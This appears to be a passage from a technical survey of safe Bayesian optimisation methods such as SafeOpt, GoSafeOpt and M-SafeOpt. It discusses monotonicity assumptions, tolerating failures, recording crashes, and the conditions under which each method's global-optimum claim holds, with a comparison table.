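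Losalka and Scarlett tested M-SafeOpt only in simulation, including a simulated two-drug trial where toxicity rose with both doses and benefit peaked at intermediate ones. M-SafeOpt sampled no unsafe combinations and its average regret kept falling, while SafeOpt-MC kept testing poor combinations near the safety limit. Knowing a function's structure can also help without assuming monotonicity. For example, SGP-UCB can estimate all of a function's coefficients if the known safe starting points are varied enough.

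### Accepting some failures

A search that can tolerate occasional failures can try settings beyond the gap. EIC does this because it never rules out an unexplored region. Far from any data, a GP whose prior mean equals the threshold gives each setting a 50% chance of being safe, so a promising setting there still gets a high score.

In the two-region example, the settings outside the first region cover a length of 7.5, of which 2.5 is safe. If a search picks among them at random, each pick has a one-in-three chance of landing in the second region, and the search fails twice on average before it finds it. The chance of using up the failure budget first is 30% with a budget of three failures and 1.7% with a budget of ten. If the second region made up only 1% of the unexplored settings, the average would be 99 failures. A good model can lower these numbers, but readings from the first region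 may reveal little about where to look.

After a crash, the experimenter often has no score to record. Stenger and colleagues describe several ways to include the crash in the data. A fixed bad score is easy to use, but it creates a sudden drop that a smooth GP may spread to nearby safe settings, hiding a narrow safe region. Another method enters a pessimistic GP prediction in place of the missing score. Others train a separate classifier, or use a GP that learns from scores and crashes together. All of these methods steer later trials away from known crashes, but they don't guarantee that the next trial will be safe.

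Conformal methods could use their permitted violations in the same way. Once a trial succeeds, repeated readings there can establish a new seed from which SafeOpt can expand. SafeOpt's usual guarantee covers these later steps but not the whole run.

### When "globally optimal" is true

Several of these papers promise a global optimum, but each promise depends on a condition about the unknown system:

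| Approach | What it finds | When this is the global safe optimum |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with several seeds | Best value reachable from any seed, to within ε | One of the seeds can reach the optimum |
| GoSafe | Best value in an enlarged reachable set, to within ε | The optimal controller never drives the system to the edge of the states from which GoSafe can learn to recover |
| GoSafeOpt | Global safe optimum, to within ε | At some round, the optimum is reachable from the settings certified so far |
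| M-SafeOpt | Average regret against the global safe optimum tends to zero, for suitable kernels | s = 0 is safe for every x, and both growth rates are valid |
| CoSBO | Best value reachable from the regions it certifies | The borrowed data are reliable and lead to the optimum's region |

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt can miss a safe controller. In the tank example, suppose the best controller raises the level to 1.9 m and holds it there. It never breaks the 2 m limit, but the computer stops it just above 1.7 m. More safe trials may widen the permitted range, since a controller that holds the level at 1.5 m adds new states to the record. But such a controller also has a smaller safety margin, so the states it adds may not extend the range far enough.

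Sukhija and colleagues call GoSafeOpt the first algorithm of its kind that is provably safe and optimal for systems with many state coordinates. Their main theorem guarantees that GoSafeOpt finds the best setting once the search has certified a setting from which the optimum is reachable. It does not guarantee that the search will reach such a setting, but an appendix gives further conditions under which it will. They also offer a faster check for when to switch to the backup, which keeps the safety guarantee but gives up the optimality guarantee.

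For both algorithms, "global" means across a finite list of controller settings. Neither algorithm can find a second safe region so narrow that it falls between two entries on the list.
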